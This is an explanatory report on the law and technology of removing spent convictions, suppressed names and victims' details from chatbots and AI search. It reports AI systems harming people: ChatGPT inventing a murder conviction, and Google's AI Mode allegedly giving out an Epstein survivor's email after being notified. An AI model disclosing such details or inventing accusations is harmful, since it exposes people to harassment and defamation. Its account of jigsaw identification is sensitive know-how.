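Roe would also need evidence. Staufer and Morehouse asked a data protection lawyer how their tool's results might support an erasure request in Europe. The lawyer recommended recording the date, the model version, the exact prompts and how consistently the model gave the answer, and suggested a stable, shareable link to the results. A well-prepared request would therefore give the company a dated document linking Roe to an arrest it may never have known about.

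California's deletion platform sends data brokers codes to match against their entries. Those codes would not be enough to remove a record from a language model. Training the model to be less likely to produce a sentence involves raising the sentence's negative log-likelihood, which a training program can calculate only from the readable text.

Jane Roe could ask the developer to remove everything about her, giving only her name. But the weights do not separate people by date of birth, so this could also remove information about other people named Jane Roe. It could also remove information about her professional achievements along with the arrest.

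Some newer methods require less information from the person. *Confess What You Know* (2026) builds the forget set from what the model recalls about someone, without the original documents, and checks for invented facts. Roe would not have to describe her arrest, but the developer would have to get the model to write out everything it could about her, including any accusations, and then work out which were real. Like the landlord, the developer's staff could not tell an expunged arrest from an invented one by asking the court.

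Roe may disclose the least by giving the developer the web address of the newspaper story. The developer could search its training data for that address, use the text it finds as the forget set, and then delete her request. This requires developers to keep searchable records of their training data, and Roe would have to find every page that mentions her.

Roe can't easily find out beforehand whether she needs to request removal. Staufer and Morehouse's tool kept participants' full answers in their browsers, but it had to send their names and the first two characters of each answer to OpenAI. If an arrest appeared only once in a local paper, the model may well have retained nothing about it, so Roe's request could give an AI company a record that its model could not have repeated.

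## European erasure rights, from Google links to ChatGPT answers

American courts have refused to make publishers take down true stories about erased arrests. European law usually leaves such stories online too, but people can ask a search engine to stop showing the stories in results for their name, which is called delisting. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, also lets people ask companies to erase their personal data, and some now ask chatbot developers to do this. A search engine can comply by dropping a link, but it is much less clear what a chatbot developer has to do.

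### The Google Spain ruling

Delisting began with a complaint from a Spanish man. Google searches for his name returned links to two 1998 newspaper notices about a forced sale of his property to pay social security debts, which he had long since settled. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that he could have Google remove the links, even though the newspaper had published the notices lawfully and could keep them online.

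The court held Google responsible for its own use of personal data, separately from the newspaper. It reasoned that searching for a name gathers scattered pages into a profile of the person that the searcher could hardly have put together otherwise. Privacy therefore usually outweighs the public's interest in finding a page through someone's name, but may not, for example, if the person has a role in public life.

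The New Jersey and Connecticut cases depended on whether an expungement could make a true story false. The European court asked whether it was still fair for a search for someone's name to lead to the story, so Google may have to delist a story even if it is true. According to Fortune (2018), the test is whether the information is "inaccurate, inadequate, irrelevant or excessive".

Google makes the first decision on a removal request, and a person it turns down can go to a regulator or a court. By February 2018 it had received 655,000 requests covering almost 2.5 million links, and had removed 43.4 percent of the links.

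Figures on crime are older and cruder. The Verge's *A new look at the people erasing themselves from Google Search* describes data that Google accidentally left in the source code of a web page, covering 218,320 requests made between May 2014 and March 2015. Google had granted 101,461 of them, or 46 percent. The Guardian, which found the data, counted 728 granted requests that Google had labelled "serious crime", less than 1 percent of those granted. Because this is a share of successful requests, it doesn't measure how often people with convictions succeeded. Google may also have filed many requests about minor offences under private information, by far its largest category.

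### Two men with spent convictions

Two English businessmen with spent convictions sued Google after it refused most or all of their requests to remove links. The High Court decided both cases in April 2018, the first time an English court had ruled on the right to be forgotten, according to Inforrm's *NT1 and NT2 v Google Inc* (2018). The judge, Mr Justice Warby, called the men NT1 and NT2 and put identifying details in private judgments, so that suing would not publicise the convictions they wanted to hide.

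NT1 had been involved with a property business that dealt with the public. A court convicted him in the late 1990s. In June 2014 he asked Google to remove six links, and it blocked one. NT2's business had faced public opposition over its environmental practices. In April 2015 his lawyers asked Google to remove eight links. Google refused nine days later, saying the links concerned his professional life and were of substantial public interest.

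The table shows the main differences, taken from *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC* (Warby, 2018) and the High Court's official summary (2018).

| | NT1, who lost | NT2, who won |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | Conspiracy to account falsely | Conspiracy to carry out surveillance |
| Plea | Convicted after a trial | Guilty |
| Sentence | Four years | Six months |
| Accuracy of the linked pages | All six complaints failed | One newspaper item was misleading |
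| Attitude in court | No remorse, and misled the court | Honest and remorseful |
| Current work | Still in business, so his honesty mattered | In a quite different field |

The judge weighed these facts using criteria drafted by European data protection regulators, none of which is decisive alone. He found that knowing about NT1's conviction still helped people judge whether to trust him in business. NT2's conviction did not involve dishonesty and had little bearing on his present work, so nobody needed a warning about it.

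Nobody in the case argued that the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act settled the matter, although its protection applies "for all purposes in law". The judge weighed the Act's policy alongside the other factors and gave it little weight for NT1, partly because of the length of the sentence. Until 2014, a sentence of more than 30 months could never become spent, and the new rules raised that limit to four years. Parliament has since let most longer sentences become spent, which weakens that part of the reasoning.

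A critic could object that the ruling counted the type of offence and NT1's lack of remorse against him, although the Act ignores both in most cases. One reply is that delisting also affects members of the public, who may want to check whom they are dealing with and whom the Act barely restricts. Lawyers on both sides had called their cases "overwhelming", but the judge thought the matter more finely balanced.

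NT2 waited three years for his order and received no compensation, because Google had taken reasonable care. Most people with a spent conviction could not afford such a case, so Google's first decision on their request is usually final unless a regulator steps in.

### Whether a model's weights contain personal data

Suppose an Irish court convicted a man named Owen Tarrish of theft in 2009. The conviction is now spent, but the local newspaper's story is still online. If he wants a chatbot's developer to erase the conviction from its model, he first faces a dispute over whether a model contains anything to erase.

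In July 2024 the data protection authority in Hamburg, Germany, argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that a language model does not store personal data. A model splits text into fragments and stores numerical relationships between them, and in the authority's view none of the stored numbers refers to an identifiable person. Storing a model would therefore not count as processing personal data, and Tarrish could not demand erasure from the weights. He could still exercise his rights over a chatbot's inputs and answers, and the developer would still need a lawful basis for using personal data in training.

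The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different view in Opinion 28/2024, published that December. It wrote that information from training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it, so regulators should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, its developer has to show that the chance of obtaining personal data from it, through deliberate extraction or ordinary questions, is insignificant.

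Staufer's tests support the Board's view for well-known people, while Hamburg's view may often be right in practice about a man who appeared in one local story. But the Board's test applies to the model as a whole, so a developer can't call a model anonymous if it can still output other people's birth dates, even if it no longer retains information about Tarrish.

The dispute makes little difference when a landlord asks ChatGPT about Tarrish, because both views let him object to the answer. It matters more when a developer publishes a model's weights. Hamburg's view is that a company doesn't hold personal data just because it downloads and stores the weights. The Board thinks it may, in which case the company would have duties to the people whose data the weights contain.

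In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) reviewed the legal and technical obstacles to erasing or correcting data in models. They argue that a developer has to examine the model itself, because it may not have retained something in its training data or may produce things that were never there. But no technique reliably finds everything a model has retained about one person. The French regulator, CNIL, accepts that developers generally can't do this today, and that a developer could refuse a request by demonstrating that it can't. Grasshoff and colleagues call this a potentially dangerous loophole, since it would be easier to refuse requests about models that are harder to inspect.

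Legal opinion is also divided on whether people can demand that a developer retrain a model to erase their data. Some scholars argue that the right to erasure entitles them to, because no other method has been proven to guarantee removal. CNIL says that developers may in principle refuse because retraining is very expensive. Machine unlearning is cheaper but has its own privacy risk, because someone who can question the model before and after the change may be able to work out what the developer removed.

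Grasshoff and colleagues do not consider an output filter to be erasure, because the data stays in the model. They see filters mainly as an emergency measure for when any other measure would be disproportionate.

"Models in the dark" are the versions that other companies build from a published model. The GDPR requires a company that has made data public to take reasonable steps to tell others about an erasure request, but people have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, and Meta could hardly reach them all. If Tarrish persuaded a developer to retrain its published model to remove his conviction, a chatbot built on an earlier version could still repeat it, and he might not know which model that chatbot used.

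### What OpenAI does with a removal request

OpenAI accepts requests to keep personal information out of ChatGPT's answers, including from people without an account. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, Tarrish would fill in a form, list the details that appear in answers, link to the chats where they appeared, explain why OpenAI should remove them and prove his identity, for example with a government ID.

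Staff then weigh Tarrish's privacy against free expression and the public interest. They consider whether he has a public role, how old, accurate and sensitive the information is, what harm it does and whether it comes from an official source. For a conviction, they also consider whether the information reflects the outcome of the case and whether the public still has an interest in it. No single factor is decisive. If OpenAI refuses, Tarrish can complain to his national regulator.

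These factors are close to the ones Warby used, but OpenAI applies them to documents and does not investigate disputed facts. Warby heard both men cross-examined, and his view of their honesty and remorse helped decide the result. A reviewer reading NT1's form would have seen an old, spent conviction and probably a claim that he had changed.

If OpenAI grants the request, it blocks the details from appearing in answers and filters them out of future training, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). It does not remove anything from its existing model. OpenAI told Canadian regulators that this is not currently feasible because each training step depends on all the earlier ones.

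| Where the conviction may be | After OpenAI grants the request |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers | OpenAI blocks the details |
| The current model's weights | No change |
| Future OpenAI models | OpenAI filters the verified details out of the training data |
| The newspaper's website and search engines | No change |
| Other companies' chatbots | No change |

OpenAI does this only for information it can verify as belonging uniquely to the person asking, typically through an email address or phone number. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes one case. The Irish commission, which oversees OpenAI in Europe, had received a complaint from the Netherlands by someone who wanted a copy of all their personal data used in training. OpenAI replied that its training data is not indexed by person. It could search for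 a specific email address, and found no instance of the complainant's. It offered to filter the person's verified data out of future training and not to train on content from their account.

That search would do little for Tarrish, because a newspaper report of a theft case might give his name, age and street but probably not his email address. OpenAI could search for his email address, correctly report that it had found nothing, and still have the story in its training data.

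His unusual name may help him. If someone has a common name and OpenAI can't identify them another way, it says only whether the name appears in its training data. A John Murphy with a spent conviction may therefore be unable to get his details blocked, because OpenAI can't tell which John Murphy a document describes. A landlord would have the same trouble, which gives Murphy some protection. But a landlord who also knows his town and occupation could narrow the search, while OpenAI might still refuse to act.

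The Canadian regulators found that these practices had not met the law's requirements for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired. The federal commissioner accepted OpenAI's newer measures as adequate, but British Columbia and Alberta still found that OpenAI lacked valid consent to train on personal data from the web. One new tool masks names, phone numbers and other private details in web text before training. If it works well, newer models should learn about fewer old arrests of private people, though OpenAI keeps the unmasked text.

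OpenAI can now also block a single detail about a public figure and leave the rest available. It generally treats people as public figures if they have a large online presence, such as a Wikipedia page. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada said it lacked the evidence to judge how well OpenAI decides whose information to keep.

### The names that ChatGPT would not say

At the end of November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot stopped mid-answer whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the names of two American law professors had the same effect, and users soon found others. An output filter was cutting off the answers, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

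Several people whose names ChatGPT blocked had complained that it defamed them, according to Willison (2024) in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*. One, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue over an invented accusation and later settled with OpenAI. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* dates the block on his name to about a month after his threat. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake.

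Blocking a name stops the false accusation from coming back, but it affects everyone else with that name. A teacher who pasted in a class list with a David Mayer on it would have got an error message, and so would a David Mayer who wanted help with his CV. Someone who didn't want ChatGPT to summarise a web page could have added the name to the page.

The block can also harm the person it is meant to protect. Strangers worked out half a dozen blocked names within days, and journalists then wrote about why those people might have been blocked. If OpenAI had blocked Tarrish's name because of a spent conviction, a landlord who saw the chat break off would have a reason to search for him on Google.

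The filter covered only OpenAI's consumer apps, not its service for software developers. A company with a tenant-screening tool built on the same models would still have received the names. A person checking ChatGPT to see whether a block worked would not have known this.

A narrower filter might stop an answer only if Tarrish's name appeared close to words such as "theft" or "convicted". It would let him use ChatGPT for his CV. But it would miss an answer saying that he "did time" in 2009, and it would block a news story about a judge called Owen Tarrish who sentenced a thief. A second model could check the meaning of each answer and handle more of these cases correctly but, like unlearning, it would need a readable description of the conviction.

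### The Norwegian man ChatGPT accused of murder

Sometimes there is no record to erase because ChatGPT has invented the crime. When a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. *AI hallucinations* (2025), by the Vienna privacy organisation noyb, explains that the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town, which made the rest more believable. noyb filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority on March 20, 2025.

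The complaint relies on the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate. noyb asks the authority to make OpenAI delete the answer, adjust its model to stop such errors and pay a fine. It argues that a notice saying ChatGPT can make mistakes does not excuse a company from the rule. According to Euronews (2025), OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that web search has since made its answers more accurate.

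noyb agrees that ChatGPT stopped accusing the man once it began to search the web for people it was asked about. Its remaining objection is that the false story may still be in the model. Nothing shows that the model ever held it, since it could have made up the crime on the spot. The correct details are a little harder to explain. A model could guess the number and sex of a man's children without much luck, but guessing his home town is harder.

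Web search protects a man with an invented conviction because the model reads real pages about him, which mention no crime. Tarrish's conviction is real, so the same search would lead to the newspaper story. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it can now handle a correction request by prompting the model to search for current information about the person, which would be the wrong remedy for Tarrish. In the regulators' tests, GPT-4 with web browsing disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5, which could not browse, when asked the same questions.

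Invented facts about people also seem to have become rarer. OpenAI reported that when its GPT-5 model wrote short biographies, 3.7 percent of the results were hallucinated without web search and 1.0 percent with it. Those tests mostly concern notable people, and models have much less information about private people.

The Irish Data Protection Commission had taken the lead on the Norwegian complaint by June 2025, but noyb still listed it as pending 20 months after filing. An earlier noyb complaint, about a public figure's wrong date of birth, was also pending in late 2025. OpenAI had said it could block the date for certain prompts but could not correct it. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several GDPR violations, including a breach of the accuracy rule (Chiara, 2025). The Court of Rome annulled that fine on March 18, 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's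 *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

### A German court on Google's AI Overviews

A German court has gone further, in a case about false statements rather than data protection. Some of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a model writes above the ordinary search results, wrongly linked two German publishing companies to subscription scams. The companies complained by letter and email, and Google replied that it could not process complaints sent that way. They then used its online form, and Google asked for more information, according to the judgment.

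On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) issued an interim injunction in case 26 O 869/26 that forbids Google from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court held that the overviews are Google's own content rather than search results, so Google is directly liable for them and can't use the legal protections for search engines and for companies that host other people's material.

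PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains the ruling. The overviews are worded differently from their sources and contained claims that appeared in none of them. Treating the overviews as search results would also leave people harmed by false machine-written claims without a legal remedy, because there would be no author to sue.

The ruling is not final, and Google said it would appeal, according to Deutsche Welle's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026). The ruling concerned companies and false claims, so it does not settle what would happen if an overview accurately reported Tarrish's theft. The point about claims found in no source would not help him, because the newspaper story is a source. Nor could he say there was no author to complain to, since he could go to the newspaper. He would have to rely mostly on the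 overview being in Google's own words, and then show that the law forbids Google itself from mentioning a spent conviction.

A claimant might succeed in some countries. NT2 won his English case under both data protection law and the law on misuse of private information. But if an AI overview is Google's own speech, Google could claim the legal protection given to publishers. In 2018 it argued that its search results qualified for a journalism exemption, and the judge, Warby, rejected this because Google did not process the information only for journalistic purposes. A news summary looks more like journalism than a list of links does, so Google might make the argument again with a better chance of success.

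### Whether a delisted page can still feed an AI answer

If Google agrees to delist the newspaper story about Tarrish, the page stays on the newspaper's website. Warby pointed out that a delisting order only stops the link from appearing "in response to a search on the claimant's name". Someone who searches for thefts in the town in 2009 may still find it through Google.

This limit makes sense for a list of links, because a person who searches for an old theft is probably not investigating Tarrish. It works less well for a system that searches on the user's behalf. A landlord might ask an AI search service what work Tarrish used to do, learn that he managed a hardware shop in Ennis, and then ask whether there was ever any trouble at the shop. The system could then search for "hardware shop Ennis theft 2009", which doesn't contain his name. It would find his name on the delisted page and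 answer that the manager, Owen Tarrish, stole from the till.

Whether this would breach his rights is open to argument. A delisting literally covers the link and not the text, and the answer might not show the link at all. In the English case, Google accepted responsibility for the results it displays for a person's name, but admitted nothing about earlier steps such as finding and indexing pages. Google could describe fetching a page for a model to read as one of those earlier steps. But the reasoning in *Google Spain* applies to the landlord's conversation at least as strongly as to a list of links, because the court objected to a name search that gathers scattered facts into a profile, and the system's answer is itself a written profile.

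Google could close this gap more easily than it can filter names. A delisting in effect pairs one name with one web address. The system could track the people a conversation is about and drop any page delisted for one of them before the model reads it. Other people called Owen Tarrish would be unaffected, the chat would not break off, and Google would not need a description of the theft. Like delisting from ordinary search results, the method would fail if another site copied the story to a new address. The system might also sometimes fail to recognise whom a conversation is about.

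A delisting by Google applies only to Google. Warby assumed in his judgment that other search engines would follow a successful claim against Google, but a chatbot's developer may never hear of the claim. OpenAI tells people to contact other platforms separately, so Tarrish would have to make his case again to each company. A developer that trains a model on a crawl of the newspaper's site does not search for his name, so the delisted story looks like any other page.

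## Google's AI search and names that the law protects

Google's AI search has given out names that the law protects, according to reporters in New Zealand and a lawsuit in California. In New Zealand, the names were under court suppression orders. In the California case, the US government published files identifying people whom the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had abused, then withdrew thousands of the files. Neither case involves an expunged record, but both raise the question of whether an AI search service must withhold a true fact it can find online.

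### Suppressed names in New Zealand

In February 2025 the public broadcaster RNZ reported that Google was naming people whose identities New Zealand courts had suppressed. The names appeared in AI Overviews and in a feature that lists what other people have searched for. The reporters could not describe most of the cases without breaching the orders themselves. Their one example was a former president of the Act Party who had sexually abused two teenage boys in the 1990s, and whose name suppression had recently lapsed after two years. While the order was in force, Google could name him to someone who asked which prominent political figure was facing charges.

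When the report appeared, Google had not explained where its systems got the names. The two features probably got them in different ways. Search suggestions generally reflect what other users type, so if enough people who know a defendant's name search for it together with the case, Google can suggest it to a stranger even if no web page links the name to the case. AI Overviews rely more on web pages, so they can repeat a name from a foreign news site or an anonymous forum post.

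AI search can also work out a name that no page gives. Suppose a court in Wellington suppresses the name of a surgeon charged with assault. One newspaper reports that he is a surgeon in the city, which leaves perhaps 150 people. Another gives his age as 58, which leaves four or five. A third mentions that he sits on a school board, and only one of them does. Lawyers call this jigsaw identification. A determined reader could do it in an afternoon with hospital websites and a list of school board members. An AI search service that runs several searches and combines the results could do it in seconds for someone only mildly curious.

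Google's AI search could also name the wrong man. If one newspaper got the surgeon's age wrong, the search might identify a different surgeon as the accused, and newspapers could not clear him by printing the right name because the law protects it.

New Zealand's Criminal Procedure Act 2011 partly covers jigsaw identification, because a suppressed "name" includes any details likely to identify the person. A newspaper that printed all three facts about the surgeon might breach the order without naming him. But if three newspapers each print one fact, it is hard to blame any of them, and the service that combines the facts is the first to name him.

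Google could not avoid liability just by showing that none of its staff knew about an order, because even an unintended breach is an offence. It might argue that an answer to one user is not publication. The university official won on a similar point, but had told only a few managers with a genuine interest in knowing.

Whether New Zealand can enforce an order against an American company is less certain. Orders have no force against news outlets abroad, but Google differs from those outlets because it gives people in New Zealand answers tailored to the country. Under the Crimes Act 1961, an offence counts as committed in New Zealand if any event needed to complete it happens there, even if the offender is overseas. A prosecutor could argue that a name appearing on a screen in Auckland is such an event.

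The prosecutor would also have to charge the right company. In *A v Google New Zealand* (2012), a defamation case, the High Court ruled out a claim against Google's local subsidiary because the American parent ran the search engine. Even if a court convicted the parent, it could fine the company at most NZ$100,000, which would matter to Google mainly as bad publicity.

Public criticism has led Google to change a service before. In December 2018 a Google service that emailed subscribers about popular searches sent out the name of a man accused of murdering a British tourist in Auckland, although his name was under interim suppression. The software picked out his name because many people were searching for it, so the email could go out without anyone writing an article that named him. Google said nobody had sent it the suppression order. New Zealand's justice minister criticised the company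 publicly, and in July 2019 Google suspended the emails in New Zealand.

Google was asking to be told about each order, like the data brokers who say they never heard about an expungement. New Zealand's courts could do that, but it would give an overseas company a running list of the names the courts want to protect.

An AI search service could protect most of these names without a list. People who want to identify a suppressed defendant usually describe the case and ask who it is. The service could recognise such questions and decline to name anyone in a pending New Zealand case unless established New Zealand news outlets had already done so. Local journalists have to know about suppression orders, so if they all report a case without a name, there is probably an order. The rule would sometimes withhold a name that was lawful to give, for example when the local press had not covered the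 case. That seems a small drawback, since anyone who needed the name could still ask the court.

The rule would not stop someone who starts with a name and asks whether that person has been in court. To handle that question, the service would have to know whom an order protects, or report a person's pending charges only if the local press had linked the person to them.

Steven Price, a media law expert at Victoria University of Wellington, told RNZ that he was not surprised, because suppression has always been vulnerable to people posting names online. He estimated that only about a dozen cases a year involve a high-profile person with name suppression, and that about 1 percent of all cases involve suppression of any kind. Most of those orders protect children or victims of sexual assault. Price said it would be more concerning if Google's AI started naming victims, but he thought it very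 unlikely that it could get their names. He was probably right about New Zealand, where few victims' names ever reach the web, but a year later the US government published about 100 victims' details online.

### The release of the Epstein files

Epstein died in a federal jail in August 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. In November 2025 Congress passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which required the government to publish its unclassified files about him, except for victims' personal information. Between December 19, 2025 and January 30, 2026, the Department of Justice published about 3.5 million pages.

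Some of those pages identified victims. According to Erickson, Kramer and Osborne's *Class Action Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Damages* (2026), which the lawyers filed for a survivor suing as Jane Doe 1, the details included full names, phone numbers, email addresses, home cities, occupations and photographs. The lawyers allege that in some files the department drew black boxes over words that a reader could still copy and paste into another program, and that other files kept the original text in hidden data. They also allege that the department did not check foreign-language documents, or files that its software could not open, for victims' details.

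The agency also allegedly hid different parts of a survivor's details in different documents, so a reader who compared them could fill in the gaps. The Washington Times (2026) reported that persistent readers could identify people by combining partial information. The surgeon's case involved the same problem, but here one agency published all the pieces.

Survivors' lawyers wrote to the Justice Department in February 2026 about thousands of redaction errors and asked it to take down millions of documents, according to CP24's *Epstein survivors sue Justice Department and Google over release of private information* (2026). On February 5, officials told a federal judge that they had withdrawn at least 9,500 documents. They blamed human and technical errors. The department also published corrected versions of some files.

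By then other people had copies. Volunteers had built searchable databases from the files, including Jmail, a website that displays Epstein's emails as though they were in an inbox. According to the survivors, some victims' names, email addresses and photographs were still fully viewable in July 2026.

### What Google's AI Mode allegedly answered

AI Mode is a conversational version of Google Search in which a model answers questions. According to the complaint, it breaks a question into smaller ones, runs many related searches at once and writes a single answer from the results. Asking whether a woman was in the Epstein files might trigger searches for her name with the word "Epstein", for emails from her and for databases of the files.

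AI Mode runs many searches, which makes it more likely to find a surviving copy of a withdrawn document. If a single search had a 10 percent chance of finding the last copy, ten independent searches would have about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real searches on one subject overlap, so the gain is smaller, but a record that is merely hard to find is still less protected from AI Mode than from a search engine that runs the user's words once.

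Jane Doe 1's lawyers say that AI Mode, when asked on different devices whether her name appeared in the files the department had released, repeatedly answered that it did. The answer they quote cites "unredacted documents and searchable databases like Jmail". It allegedly described her as the sender of several messages and gave her full email address, with a link that let anyone email her with one click.

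Unlike the user in New Zealand, who had a description and wanted a name, this user already had the woman's name and learned that she was connected with Epstein. A new colleague or a date could ask the same question without any idea what the answer would be. According to the complaint, strangers have called and emailed survivors, threatening them and accusing them of conspiring with Epstein.

Withdrawing the original files might not have changed this answer, because it drew partly on Jmail. To keep the woman's address out of AI Mode, Google would have had to block the copies too, or stop the model from including the address in its answers.

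She says she and her lawyers notified Google several times in February and March 2026, listing specific web addresses and the content they objected to. AI Mode allegedly gave the quoted answer weeks after her first request. If a jury believes this, Google cannot claim, as it could about the New Zealand email in 2018, that it did not know what its system was disclosing.

The lawyers also say that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity gave no information about victims in similar repeated tests. This supports the claim that Google could have done better, which matters because a negligence claim depends on what a reasonable company would have done. But a chatbot might return nothing because it didn't search the web or because its search missed the page, rather than because it was cautious. The lawyers also chose which tests to describe. A fair comparison would give each system the same questions with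 web search switched on and check which pages it fetched.

They suggest that Google could exclude particular documents, filter out survivors' contact details or keep identifying material out of answers to general questions about Epstein. Excluding documents would be easiest if the Justice Department told search companies which files it had withdrawn. It could list the files by their serial numbers without naming survivors, and Google could use the numbers to recognise copies on other sites. The complaint accuses the government of doing nothing to make other websites take the material down.

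But such a list would have to stay confidential, because anyone who downloaded all 3.5 million pages in January could use it to find the files most likely to name victims. Virginia addresses the same danger by requiring record sellers to erase each sealing notice after acting on it. A search company, though, would need to keep the list for as long as copies were online.

### The lawsuit since March 2026

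Jane Doe 1 sued the United States and Google on March 26, 2026, in federal court in Northern California. She asked to represent everyone whose details the release had exposed.

Her claim against the government relies on the Privacy Act of 1974, which forbids federal agencies to disclose certain records about a person without written consent. The records must come from a system that the agency searches by name or another personal identifier. To win damages, she has to prove that the disclosure was intentional or wilful. A successful claimant gets at least $1,000, so a class of 100 would get at least $100,000 in total.

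The Privacy Act does not apply to private companies, so Jane Doe 1 relies on California law against Google. She is suing for unfair business practices, publicising private facts, negligence and negligently causing emotional distress. To win the private facts claim, she has to show that Google publicly disclosed something private, that a reasonable person would find the disclosure highly offensive, and that the public had no legitimate interest in it. Google could reply that the facts stopped being private when the government published them. The former aide in New Jersey lost to that argument, but his conviction had been public for years before a judge expunged it. Jane Doe 1's details became public through a release that she says was unlawful from the start.

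Her lawyers held back a claim under California's law against doxxing, which means publishing someone's personal details to frighten them or get others to harass them. They said they would add it if Google's internal documents showed that intent. It would be hard to prove that Google wanted users to harass survivors, and carelessness would not be enough.

On June 8, four more survivors joined the suit and the plaintiffs added xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, as a defendant, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Jane Doe 1 v. United States of America*. They allege that Google and xAI kept displaying survivors' details after the government had removed or redacted them and survivors had asked the companies to stop.

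All three defendants asked the court in August to dismiss the case. The government argued that the disclosure was not wilful, as Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional* reported. The survivors reply, in essence, that officials chose to publish quickly while knowing that their systems could not reliably catch victims' names. Which account is right depends on what officials knew before they published, and the government holds most of that evidence.

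Judge Virginia DeMarchi gave similar reasons on September 28 for letting the survivors start gathering evidence from the government. She paused evidence-gathering from Google and xAI, because she could decide their request from the written claims alone.

IBTimes UK's *Judge Allows Epstein Survivors' Privacy Lawsuit to Proceed* (2026) reported on November 26 that the Privacy Act claim could go ahead. The survivors still have to prove the claim. They bring it only against the government, so the ruling does not settle anything about AI search.

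The court has not decided whether the claims against Google and xAI are valid. The survivors filed a second revised complaint on November 13, and the judge denied the companies' request to dismiss the earlier version as moot because the new complaint had replaced it. Both companies can ask again. The judge has scheduled a hearing on whether the survivors can sue as a class for September 28, 2027, so a ruling on that question is unlikely before late 2027. Unless Google acts voluntarily or a court intervenes sooner, a survivor's email address could remain available through more than a year and a half of litigation.

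### Whether Section 230 covers an answer written by AI

Section 230 is an obvious defence for Google and xAI. The 1996 law says that an online service may not be treated as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie on a forum, the injured person can sue the user but generally not the forum. The law does not protect a service against claims over its own content, which includes anything it is responsible for creating or developing even "in part".

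Notifying a service about harmful content usually doesn't remove its immunity under Section 230. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted a man's phone number in advertisements for offensive T-shirts. The man received threatening calls and complained to AOL repeatedly, but a federal appeals court still found the company immune. The court reasoned that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services would delete lawful posts whenever anyone objected. Jane Doe 1's notices would therefore do little to help her if Section 230 applies, but they would matter a great deal if it doesn't.

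The judge in her case has already applied the law to complaints about removal. In December 2025 she dismissed a suit by parents and advocates who said that TikTok's and Google's tools for reporting harmful videos were faulty (Hughes, 2025, *Case alleging Google, TikTok used faulty moderation tools dismissed by US judge*). King & Spalding (2025), the law firm that represented TikTok, described the claims as largely blocked by Section 230 and the First Amendment. A federal judge in California also recently dismissed a suit against Google over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in its Play Store under Section 230, but allowed the plaintiffs to try again (Law360, *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*).

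In both of those cases, other people made the videos or the apps. An AI Mode answer is harder to classify, because Google's model writes the sentences but other people supply many of the facts.

Google can argue that an AI answer is a longer version of the snippet of text under a search result. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search for a man's name produced a snippet in which a phrase about indecency with a minor, from a case he had nothing to do with, appeared just before his name. A federal appeals court held that Google was immune because automatically choosing and trimming other people's text did not make the company its author. AI Mode allegedly told users that Jane Doe 1's name and email address were in government files, and both came from those files. On this view, the Justice Department provided the harmful information and Google only helped people find it.

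An AI search service reads huge numbers of pages that it cannot check. If it were liable for every harmful fact in them, it might refuse to answer any questions about people, including questions about officials accused of corruption.

One argument against protecting Google is that its model composed the answer. No page in the files contained the sentence confirming that Jane Doe 1 was in them, and someone with only the files would have had to find her among 3.5 million pages. The two main sponsors of Section 230, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that they did not mean it to protect what generative AI produces. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar in 2023, when the Supreme Court heard a case about YouTube's recommendations, remarking that a program that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond picking out or digesting what others have written. But the Court decided that case without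 interpreting Section 230, and summarizing search results is closer to digesting others' writing than composing a poem is.

A test from the appeals court that covers California may decide the matter. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the court held that a service loses its immunity if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com required people looking for a flatmate to state their sex and whether they had children, then used the answers to sort listings. The court held that the site could be liable for this, but not for what users chose to write in a blank comment box.

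The test produces different results for different AI answers, as the table shows.

| The AI answer | Is Section 230 likely to protect it? |
|---|---|
| Accuses someone of a crime that no page mentions | Probably not, because nobody else provided the accusation |
| Copies a protected name or address from a page | Quite possibly, because the page already contained everything unlawful |
| Works out a suppressed name from several harmless pages | Probably not, because only the combination is unlawful and the model made it |

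AI Mode's answer about Jane Doe 1 falls mostly in the second row. To move it out of that row, her lawyers can point to what AI Mode added, such as the direct confirmation and the one-click link. They describe its answers as Google's own content. Bloomberg Government's *Epstein Survivor Sues US, Google Over Release of Personal Data* quotes their complaint that Google shows survivors' details to a "vastly larger audience" than the government's site could reach. That argument will probably not be enough, since any search engine reaches a larger audience. The added link is a better argument, though many email programs and websites turn addresses into links automatically.

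Her claims also cover ordinary search results and stored copies of pages, for which Google has a much stronger defence. Even if she wins on AI Mode, the same documents could still appear in the links below it.

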